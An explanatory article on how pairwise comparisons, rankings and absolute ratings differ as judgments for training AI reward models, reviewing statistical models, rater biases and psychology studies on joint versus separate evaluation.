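# Distortions that pairwise comparisons introduce and absolute ratings do not

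## Three ways to ask for a judgment and how each becomes a reward

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on judgments of quality. A person or a language model judges responses to a prompt, and the developers turn these judgments into a numerical reward that steers further training. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. In a listwise ranking, the judge ranks three or more responses, seeing them all at once. In an absolute rating, the judge scores one response on a fixed scale without seeing any others. The same judge often gives different answers about the same responses when the form of the question changes. A judgment is distorted when the form of the question, rather than the quality of the response, causes the difference.

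Take the prompt "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and three possible responses:

- A: "About six minutes."
- B: "Six minutes from the boil for a large egg, then into cold water so it stops cooking."
- C: "Ten minutes."

Ten minutes gives a firm yolk, so C is wrong. A judge making comparisons might pick B over A, A over C and B over C. The same judge might rank them B, A, C, or, on a scale from 1 to 7, give B a 6, A a 5 and C a 2. All three methods give the same order here, but the ratings also show that C is far behind. Longer lists need more comparisons than ratings. Nine responses, for example, need nine ratings but 36 comparisons to cover every pair.

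### From choices to scores

A rating is already a number. A choice is not, and psychologists worked on the conversion long before computer scientists needed it. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed the law of comparative judgment. Each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary independently, along bell curves of equal spread s, then

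P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (s√2)),

where μ_A and μ_B are the averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weaker of two close items wins fairly often, and the weaker of two distant items almost never does, so the frequency of upsets measures the distance.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, swaps the bell curve for a logistic one:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

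Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the two models differ only in the noise they assume. Gaussian noise on each item gives Thurstone's formula, and noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, gives Bradley and Terry's. Suppose the egg responses have scores of 1.5 for B, 0.5 for A and −2 for C. Bradley and Terry's model predicts that B beats A 73% of the time, A beats C 92% of the time and B beats C 97% of the time. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change these figures, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

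For lists there is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of everything, sets it aside, then picks the best of what remains. The probability of the order B, A, C is

exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_A) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_C)),

which comes to 0.72 × 0.92, or about 66%. With two items the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out.

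Developers often have labelers rank several responses, then split the ranking into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shuffling those pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so the team processed all the pairs from a prompt together. A pair taken from a ranking also differs slightly from a pair judged by itself, because the labeler who put B above A may have had seven other responses in view, which the pairwise training data don't record.

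### The two losses

A reward model is usually a language model with an altered final layer, so that it reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number r(x, y). To train it on comparisons, developers minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

If the model scores B at 1.5 and A at 0.5, and the judge picks B, the loss is 0.31. If the judge picks A, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes A's score up and B's down. Ties need a separate rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, counted a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two scores together. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, discarded ties.

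For ratings, Bansal and colleagues used ordinary regression. They rescaled each 1-to-7 rating to a number a between 0 and 1 and minimised

(σ(r(x, y)) − a)².

If 1 maps to 0 and 7 maps to 1, B's rating of 6 becomes 0.83, and training pulls r for B toward 1.6 regardless of A's score. The rating loss therefore fixes a zero point, which the pairwise loss does not. Developers who train on comparisons have to set one by hand. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted its rewards so that responses written by labelers averaged zero.

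Most responses in a comparison dataset are compared with only one other. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had been compared 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. That is enough data to estimate each model's score directly. A reward model has to infer a response's score largely from its similarity to other responses, which also lets it score responses that no judge has seen.

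The function r(x, y) does not take the rival response as an input. Sun and colleagues state the underlying assumption that any bias a judge has depends on the prompt, the response and the judge, but not on the rival response. If real judgments do depend on the rival, training can only absorb that dependence into the scores of individual responses or treat it as noise. In *SLiC-HF* (2023), a model that directly compared two summaries predicted 73.23% of human choices, while a reward model predicted 71.34%. This small gap is compatible with such dependence, but it may equally mean that comparing is an easier task for a model to learn.

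### From reward to trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, maximised r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the penalty for drifting away. Lambert shows that in the ideal outcome, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between B and A therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by about 22,000. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It replaces r in the pairwise loss with β log(π/π_ref) and trains the language model directly on the pairs.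 Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which is true for best-of-n but not for RLHF with a drift penalty, where the size of the reward gaps also affects the result.

### Why early work chose comparisons

A rating is already a number, so asking for comparisons instead needs a reason. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, an undated essay from his blog on AI control, Paul Christiano says he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was, because that depended on what the system could do and what the alternatives were. Useful scores would also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent from one item to the next, and these requirements conflict.

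Christiano and colleagues reported the same experience in 2017. Their contractors compared pairs of one-to-two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per query. The researchers found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but reported no measurements of this. In a related experiment, they replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither method consistently won on Atari. Because the program makes no mistakes, rater noise cannot explain the robot result. The researchers attributed it to rewards that varied so much in scale that regression became difficult. A 1-to-7 rating does not have that problem.

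Researchers who evaluated chatbots had a more specific objection to numerical scores. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) notes that bias and variance differ between annotators, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) gives the example of annotators who tend to score generously. A rater who adds a point to everything turns B's 6 and A's 5 into 7 and 6, which changes both ratings but not which one is higher, as long as the scale has room for the extra point.

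When developers applied the method to language models, they mostly assumed that comparisons were better than ratings. Stiennon and colleagues justify collecting comparisons in a footnote that cites one earlier work, and *SLiC-HF* calls comparing two summaries "more reliable than pointwise rating" in passing. But comparisons were also noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the same best sample out of four only about 60% of the time, and they matched their hired labelers on 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, and those labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs. Comparisons could also cost more than ratings. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, roughly twice as much per label, because they ran each pair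 in both orders.

A plausible argument about calibration and a good deal of practical experience are thin support for a decision that set the pattern for later reward models. The pattern has still held. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps ratings separately. That reduction also discards how strongly the judge preferred the winner.

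### Side by side, or a different kind of answer?

Moving from ratings to comparisons usually changes two things at once. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, keep them apart, using a distinction they credit to Goldstein and Einhorn. Evaluation mode is whether the judge sees the options together (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). Response scale is the kind of answer the judge gives, such as a choice, a score or a price. The two can vary independently:

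| | The answer is a choice | The answer is a number |
|---|---|---|
| Responses side by side | Pairwise comparison, listwise ranking | A score for each response on a shared screen, or a grade for how much better one is |
| One response alone | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Absolute rating |

All four cells occur in practice. According to Lambert, Anthropic's labelers in its early work on Claude models graded each pair on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Anthropic used only which response they preferred for training. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) describes a hybrid by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser that combines relative assessment with continuous scales. A dataset's format doesn't reliably show how the judgments were collected. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgments, contains pairs that its builders made from scores by matching the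 top-rated response with a lower-rated one.

The distinction between evaluation mode and response scale matters when interpreting experiments. In one study that Hsee and colleagues review, people chose between two settlements of a dispute when they saw both, and rated each settlement when they saw it alone. Preferences reversed, but the mode and the response scale had both changed, so either could have caused the reversal. In another study, people named a salary for job candidates whether they saw them together or alone. Preferences reversed again, and only the mode could explain it because the response scale stayed the same.

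Evaluation mode is also a matter of degree. A person who rates fifty responses in a row remembers the earlier ones, so Hsee and colleagues count separate evaluation as pure only when each person sees a single option. A language model easily meets that condition if it starts each rating with an empty context.

One can test whether a fault comes from comparison by checking whether the judgment of one response changes when the other is removed or replaced. Suppose a judge overrates B because long answers look thorough. If B gets the same inflated 6 when rated alone, the judge is biased toward length, and switching to ratings will not fix that. If B's score rises only when the curt A is next to it, the comparison is responsible. A change caused by comparison may still be an improvement. Reading B could alert the judge that A never mentions cold water, and the resulting lower opinion of A is arguably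 more accurate.

Choices alone can only partly answer this question. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between B and C must equal the gap between B and A plus the gap between A and C, so win rates of 73% and 92% for those two pairs imply 97% for B over C. If judges picked B over C only 85% of the time, no three scores would fit all the win rates exactly. The reason could be that a response looks different depending on what it is compared with, or that judges were careless. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however wide the gap, which caps every win rate at 95%.

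A perfect fit is weak evidence that pairwise comparisons are free of distortion. Suppose judges give long responses the same bonus whenever they compare two responses side by side, but not when they judge one alone. The gaps between responses would still add up exactly, and the bonus would enter the reward as if it were quality. Detecting it requires judgments of the same responses one at a time, preferably on the same response scale.

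## How far ratings and comparisons disagree, and the errors ratings make

Measuring how much the form of the question matters requires ratings and comparisons of the same responses, which Bansal and colleagues collected in 2023. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, and hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen scored the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other thirteen compared the pairs and could answer "equal", though they were asked on screen to do so sparingly. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item, averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote on the comparisons, and checked whether the two methods produced the same result.

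They did for only 40.6% of the pairs. The breakdown, in percentages of all pairs, is:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and pairwise comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs, which is correct but makes the conflict sound worse than it is. In three-quarters of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs. Both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, so they disagreed on the winner in about 34% of those, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

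Some of the ties occur because the researchers rounded average scores to whole numbers. An answer with scores of 4, 5 and 5 ties with one that got 5, 5 and 6, since both averages round to 5.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was no more consistent as a judge. Its ratings and comparisons matched on 42% of about 42,000 pairs, and when both methods picked a winner, they picked opposite ones in 38% of pairs. Its ties arose differently because the comparison prompt did not offer a tie as an option. The researchers recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the two answers, which happened in 47% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons still disagreed half the time.

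### How much of the gap is noise

People also disagree when they answer the same question, so 40.6% means little without a baseline. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparison against the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit whenever exactly one side said "equal". Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or about 63%. By this measure, ratings predict the outcome of a comparison about as well as one more comparison does. The test slightly favors the ratings, because it compares two three-person verdicts, which should be steadier than a single vote. Some real difference between the methods probably remains, but it is much smaller than the 60% suggests.

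Raw percentages also include lucky matches. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that luck would produce if each side kept its overall mix of answers but gave them independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than luck. In the table, luck alone would produce 33% agreement, so κ = (0.406 − 0.329) / (1 − 0.329), or about 0.11. This version treats a tie against a win as harshly as a reversal. Weighted kappa charges each disagreement according to its size, usually the square of the distance, so a reversal costs four times as much as a tie against a win. It equals 1 minus the observed cost divided by the cost expected from luck. For the table it comes to 0.20, which is still low.

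However, different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, and they judged answers from a single model, many of them close in quality. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) avoided the first problem by having the same 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset both ways. The annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they picked the better response in each pair and said whether it was a little or much better. Two people judged every item.

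When the researchers compared each annotator's two sets of answers, weighted kappa was 0.50, compared with 0.20 in the Mechanical Turk data. The two answers matched exactly 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" never counts as a conflict. The remaining 12% were outright reversals, close to the 14% that Bansal and colleagues found. Two different annotators who both made comparisons matched exactly 59% of the time, so switching the method changed the answer about as often as switching the annotator.

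The same experiment casts doubt on the early assumption that comparisons are more reliable. Weighted kappa between annotators was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that also recorded the strength of each preference. Because those figures come from different scales, it is fairer to convert the ratings to preferences first, which gives a kappa of 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons were easier or less ambiguous. They also found that annotators mostly disagreed on different items under the two methods, and concluded that the difficulty comes more from the format than from the item. With only two annotators per item, though, chance disagreements could produce much the same pattern.

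A better baseline would be how often the same person gives the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With 75 comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of about eleven points, so the true rate may be no higher than the 60% Dsouza and Kovatchev found across methods. Experts can be more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, by Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), 15 specialists compared Chinese paintings, and each made the same choice 78% to 93% of the time when a pair came up again. The repeats came within the same phase of work, so some specialists may have remembered their first answer.

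### Seeing both, or choosing between them

Two experiments each change only one thing, either what the judge sees or how the judge answers. In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues showed judges both answers of a pair together and had them score each from 1 to 7. The order based on these scores differed from the order based on one-at-a-time scores for 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same share as in the main experiment. Keeping the scale fixed therefore did not visibly reduce the mismatch.

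*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the newest human data on how far ratings and comparisons disagree. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots in parallel, then ranked the four conversations and scored each from 0 to 100. The highest-scored chatbot was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.57. Without ties, that would mean people's scores contradicted their own rankings on about 21% of pairs, even though they gave both in one sitting with all four conversations in view.

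Neither experiment had people repeat the same task, so it is unclear how much of either gap comes from the change of task rather than ordinary inconsistency. The chatbots that Kirk and colleagues used were based on Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024. Better models may produce answers that are harder to tell apart, which could make mismatches more common, because mismatches tend to involve close calls. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, the two answers' scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when the comparison agreed with the ratings and 1.28 when it contradicted them.

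One of these close calls involved an instruction to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. Both answers broke the rules. Raters gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, but the people comparing them preferred the second by two votes to one, so changing one vote would have removed the reversal. One of those people explained that the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

Averages are much steadier than single labels. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, rankings and scores put the four chatbots in the same overall order. The top two differed by about 1.5 points out of 100, and this difference was statistically significant in the scores but not in the rankings.

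### Each test favours its own training data

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and they measured how often the chosen answer beat one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained model's choice 39.2% and the comparison-trained model's choice 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model's choice won 5 percentage points more often than the random answer, and the comparison-trained model's choice 4.3 points more often.

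The human judgments support only half of the paper's claim that each test favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. A win rate from 553 prompts is uncertain by about two points, so the 0.7-point lead under ratings is effectively a draw, while the 5.9-point lead under comparisons is probably real. The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the judge. With reward models built on RoBERTa-large, a smaller language model, the rating-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons.

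The two reward models had used different losses, which might have explained the result, so the researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the pairwise loss. The pattern persisted. The rating data led 46% to 42% when tested with ratings, and the comparison data led 47.3% to 45% when tested with comparisons. Pure noise would not make each kind of data do better on its own test, so the labels seem to differ systematically, in a way a reward model can learn. Most developers both train and test with comparisons, so they will tend to overestimate the improvement that a user who sees only one answer would notice.

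### Severity and use of the scale

None of this shows which method is more accurate. Ratings have their own errors, which exam boards studied for decades before people began rating chatbots. The best known is severity, which means that some raters give lower scores than others for the same work, and its opposite is leniency.

Psychometricians separate severity from quality with the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores from 1 to 5 for summaries:

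log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ_c the height of the step from score c to the next. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0 and the step from 4 to 5 is 0.5. A neutral rater (ρ = 0) is then 1.65 times as likely to give a 5 as a 4, but for a strict rater (ρ = 1) the ratio falls to 0.61.

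In a comparison, ρ cancels, because (θ_A − ρ) − (θ_B − ρ) equals θ_A − θ_B. With ratings, it may not cancel if different people rate the two responses. If a strict rater takes a point off the better egg answer and a generous rater adds a point to the other, the answers' scores change from 6 and 5 to 5 and 6. If raters are assigned at random, such errors average out in a reward model given enough data. They do not average out if strict raters see more of one kind of response, such as medical answers, because the reward model can then learn to score medical answers too low.

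Even experts differ a good deal in how severely they rate. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also differed in how often they used the ends of the scale, with one giving a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings and another in 81%. These differences arose even though the specialists had studied reference paintings for the score levels and could look at them again throughout. Each specialist judged only one category of painting, so part of the spread may reflect the paintings, but the researchers had chosen a mix of good, middling and poor work in every category.

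Language models vary more in severity than human raters do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared the scores that 12 models from four providers gave to 2,377 student essays. On the Brazilian essays, marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Yet every model's scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a developer who checks a judge only by its correlation with people will miss the largest difference between judges. On a set of English essays, the models differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) likewise found that nine language models differed from people in severity and in their use of the scale when they rated hate speech.

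Differences in severity matter when a dataset mixes judges. If one model rates every response, its severity only shifts the reward's zero point and leaves the order unchanged. The usual correction is to subtract each rater's average and divide by the spread of that rater's scores. Sunkavalli tested another method, which calibrates each model on 30 to 100 essays with human scores. This removed the constant offset and, in the worst case, reduced wrongful fails from 56% to 10%, but disagreements over particular essays remained. Asking the same model repeatedly didn't remove them either, and made its scores more consistent but no more accurate.

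Comparisons that allow ties have a smaller version of the same problem. Some of the painting specialists never declared a tie and one declared one in 26% of pairs, so annotators also differ in how large a gap they need before they name a winner.

### Drift and halo

A rater's severity can change over time, perhaps because of fatigue or the influence of earlier items. Psychometricians call this drift. Most rater models cannot detect it because, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), they treat a rater's severity and consistency as constant throughout a batch. Pairwise comparison partly protects against drift, because a rater who has become stricter is stricter with both responses in the pair.

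A language model that starts each rating afresh is not affected by fatigue, but its severity can shift when its provider replaces it with a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions, and severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If the version had changed between two groups of students, the shift would have looked like a fall in standards. Rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals detected four of the five shifts. One provider also withdrew access to a model in the middle of the study, so Sunkavalli could not use it for the English essays.

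Halo is the tendency of a general impression to spread into scores for separate qualities. A rater who likes an answer's clear prose may score its accuracy higher too. Sunkavalli removed the effects of essay quality and rater severity and found that a judge's scores on different criteria still rose and fell together. Scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the effect. The models seemed at least as prone to halo as trained human raters, but that result disappeared when both used the same scoring system. For training, halo matters most when developers collect scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, hoping to weight them separately later, because the scores then contain less separate information than their number suggests. Comparisons don't obviously help, because a judge who compares two responses on five criteria can also let one impression decide all five.

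### Ceilings and unequal steps

A rating scale has a maximum, so ratings of good responses cluster near it. A comparison has no such limit, because a judge can still prefer one of two excellent responses. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of ratings were above the midpoint of 4, even though the responses came from Alpaca, a weak model by later standards. People gave many answers a perfect 7. GPT-3.5-Turbo almost never did, but it gave most answers a 5 or a 6, which is nearly as uninformative. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did, 41% against 31% for people and 57% against 47% for the model. Clustering near the top gets worse as models improve, unless someone rewrites the scale.

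In the rating loss that Bansal and colleagues used, the ceiling rating of 7 becomes a target of 1, which σ(r) reaches only when r is infinite. Every 7 therefore keeps pushing the reward upward, though with less and less force, so the final rewards of the best responses depend partly on when training stops.

Ratings on a 1-to-7 scale are also only ordinal. A 6 is better than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. Averaging and regression both assume that it is. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that averaging can reverse a rater's true preference even when the steps are equal, because rounding to whole numbers discards fractions. Suppose a rater values responses from 0 to 5 and rounds up. System X produces two responses worth 3.0 each, and system Y produces one worth 2.1 and one worth 3.1. X is better on average,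 3.0 to 2.6, but after rounding X scores 3 and 3 while Y scores 3 and 4, so Y appears better, 3.5 to 3.0. This kind of reversal can happen only when the two systems are less than one scale point apart, which is common when a new model is compared with its predecessor.

Finer scales reduce the rounding error but do not make different people's scores comparable. One person may score everything between 0 and 10 and another everything between 90 and 100. Their average mostly reflects the second person's preferences if the differences between that person's scores are larger, and careless rescaling can hide both people's preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on an older result that averaging is safe if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and on their scores. That might work for translation, where a reference text can define "perfect", but a story or a conversation has no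 such reference.

They also tested ratings on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They made five predictions, including that larger models would beat smaller ones and that people would beat the smallest model. Average ratings on a five-point scale confirmed two of the five and put the largest model significantly ahead of human writers. The method that did better here had people read samples from two systems and then say how likely they were to prefer one system's output to the other's. The result therefore supports comparing whole systems more than it supports comparing single responses.

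### Scores that change on a second look

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that many scores may not express a preference at all. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and the researchers suspect that annotators do the same. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person gave different scores to the same or nearly the same item.

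Both datasets contain scores, but neither is a clean sample of absolute ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people rated responses on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They scored up to four responses to their opening prompt together and two at each later turn, so they could see other responses while rating each one. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, without showing them any responses.

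In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases of one person scoring two near-identical items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. They then examined 44 of these large differences where the prompt, response and model were identical. One person gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. They class this as having no real preference, but it could also be a reasonable reaction to the other responses on the screen, since a plain greeting looks better next to a bad response. Because the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, they show how far a score can move, but not how often this happens.

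The harm ratings avoid the problem of rival responses, but each person rated all 150 prompts and may have remembered earlier ones. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

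Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and that leaving out the inconsistent annotators would change the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent annotators are biased toward permissiveness, not just noisy. A ceiling on the scale could produce the same pattern, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Either way, the labels depend heavily on the choice of annotators. The study did not test whether comparisons are more stable, but the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests they have a similar problem.

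### Comparing exam scripts instead of marking them

Schools had to deal with severe and lenient markers long before AI developers did, and some adopted comparison as the solution. In *Let's stop marking exams* (2004), the British assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed that examiners decide which of two pieces of work is better, and that a statistical model in Thurstone's tradition turn their decisions into a scale. Teachers have since used this method, called comparative judgement, mainly for work that is hard to mark against a list of points, such as essays and design portfolios.

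The method needs many decisions, so Pollitt developed an adaptive version. Software estimates the quality of each script as the judging goes on and pairs scripts with similar estimates, because a decision is more informative when the result is hard to predict. Early trials reported reliability coefficients above 0.9. Such a coefficient is meant to show how much of the spread in the final scores reflects real differences rather than error.

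In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed with simulations that adaptive pairing inflates this coefficient. Even if all the scripts are equally good, some win their first few contests by luck, and the software then pairs them with other early winners. From then on they win about half the time, but against opponents whose estimates are also high, so their own estimates stay high. The model therefore produces a wide and apparently precise scale for scripts that do not differ in quality. In Bramley's simulations, even judges who chose at random could produce a respectable coefficient. This is a fault in the choice of pairs and the statistic, and it does not show that comparing is unreliable.

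Zhao and colleagues avoided the fault by giving all five specialists in a category the same fixed set of pairs, and the specialists still agreed more when comparing than when rating. To measure agreement in the same way for both methods, Zhao and colleagues converted each specialist's ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same pairs. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared and on 28.7% when they rated. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for ratings. The specialists always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, which may explain part of the difference. The advantage of comparisons is still larger than the near-zero advantage Dsouza and Kovatchev found among students judging chatbot responses.

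Comparing also took much longer than rating. The 15 specialists spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating, because each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but needed only one look for a rating. One specialist's comparisons, which took about seven hours, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five specialists' comparisons. Three specialists' ratings took under an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five specialists' ratings.

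## Why side-by-side viewing changes which attributes count

Psychologists have found that when people see two options together, they give weight to attributes that they largely ignore when they see one option alone. This explains why ratings and comparisons would disagree in a particular direction. Carelessness and severity can also make the two methods disagree, but they don't explain the direction.

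In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the dictionary with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the like-new dictionary offered more.

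Hsee's explanation is the evaluability hypothesis. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, so students who see only one dictionary judge it mostly by its cover. When they see both, they learn that one has twice as many entries, and the number of entries starts to count. The cover's influence grows much less, because people could already judge it. Preferences reverse if the hard-to-judge attribute matters enough and the options differ enough on it.

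### What the judge needs to know

An attribute is hard to judge only for someone who lacks a frame of reference. Hsee and colleagues showed this by having 294 students rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam, with one of three amounts of background. The average ratings were:

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
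|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Also the average, 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Also the worst and best, 1,100 and 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no background information, 300 extra points on the exam raised their rating by only 0.7. Students who knew the average score separated good scores from bad ones but made little distinction within each group. Students who knew the worst and best scores spread their ratings over more than five points.

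Much larger differences can also have little effect on people's judgments. In a survey that Hsee and colleagues review, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each person saw only one of the three numbers and did not know how many bird deaths were normal.

### Reversals on a single response scale

Every student in the dictionary study named a price, and everyone in the hiring study mentioned earlier, also by Hsee, named a salary. The 112 students in the hiring study considered one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both programmers offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200, but students who saw only one programmer offered the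 more experienced one $26,800 and the other $32,700.

Most of the change came from the experienced programmer, whose salary rose by $6,400 when the other candidate was visible, while the other candidate's fell by only $1,500. The students also reported a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the experience meant, as the hypothesis requires.

The change in weights is better established than the reversals. In the dictionary study, chance could plausibly explain the price difference among students who saw only one dictionary (p = 0.1). In the hiring study, it could also plausibly explain the salary difference among students who saw both candidates. But the shift between joint and separate evaluation was highly significant in both studies.

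The dispute study mentioned earlier, by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, had a more dramatic result, but the cause is less clear because the response scale changed too. Participants took the side of one homeowner in a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When participants saw the two settlements together, 75% found the $600 one more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. According to Hsee and colleagues, $600 is hard to judge on its own, while unequal treatment is obviously unpleasant.

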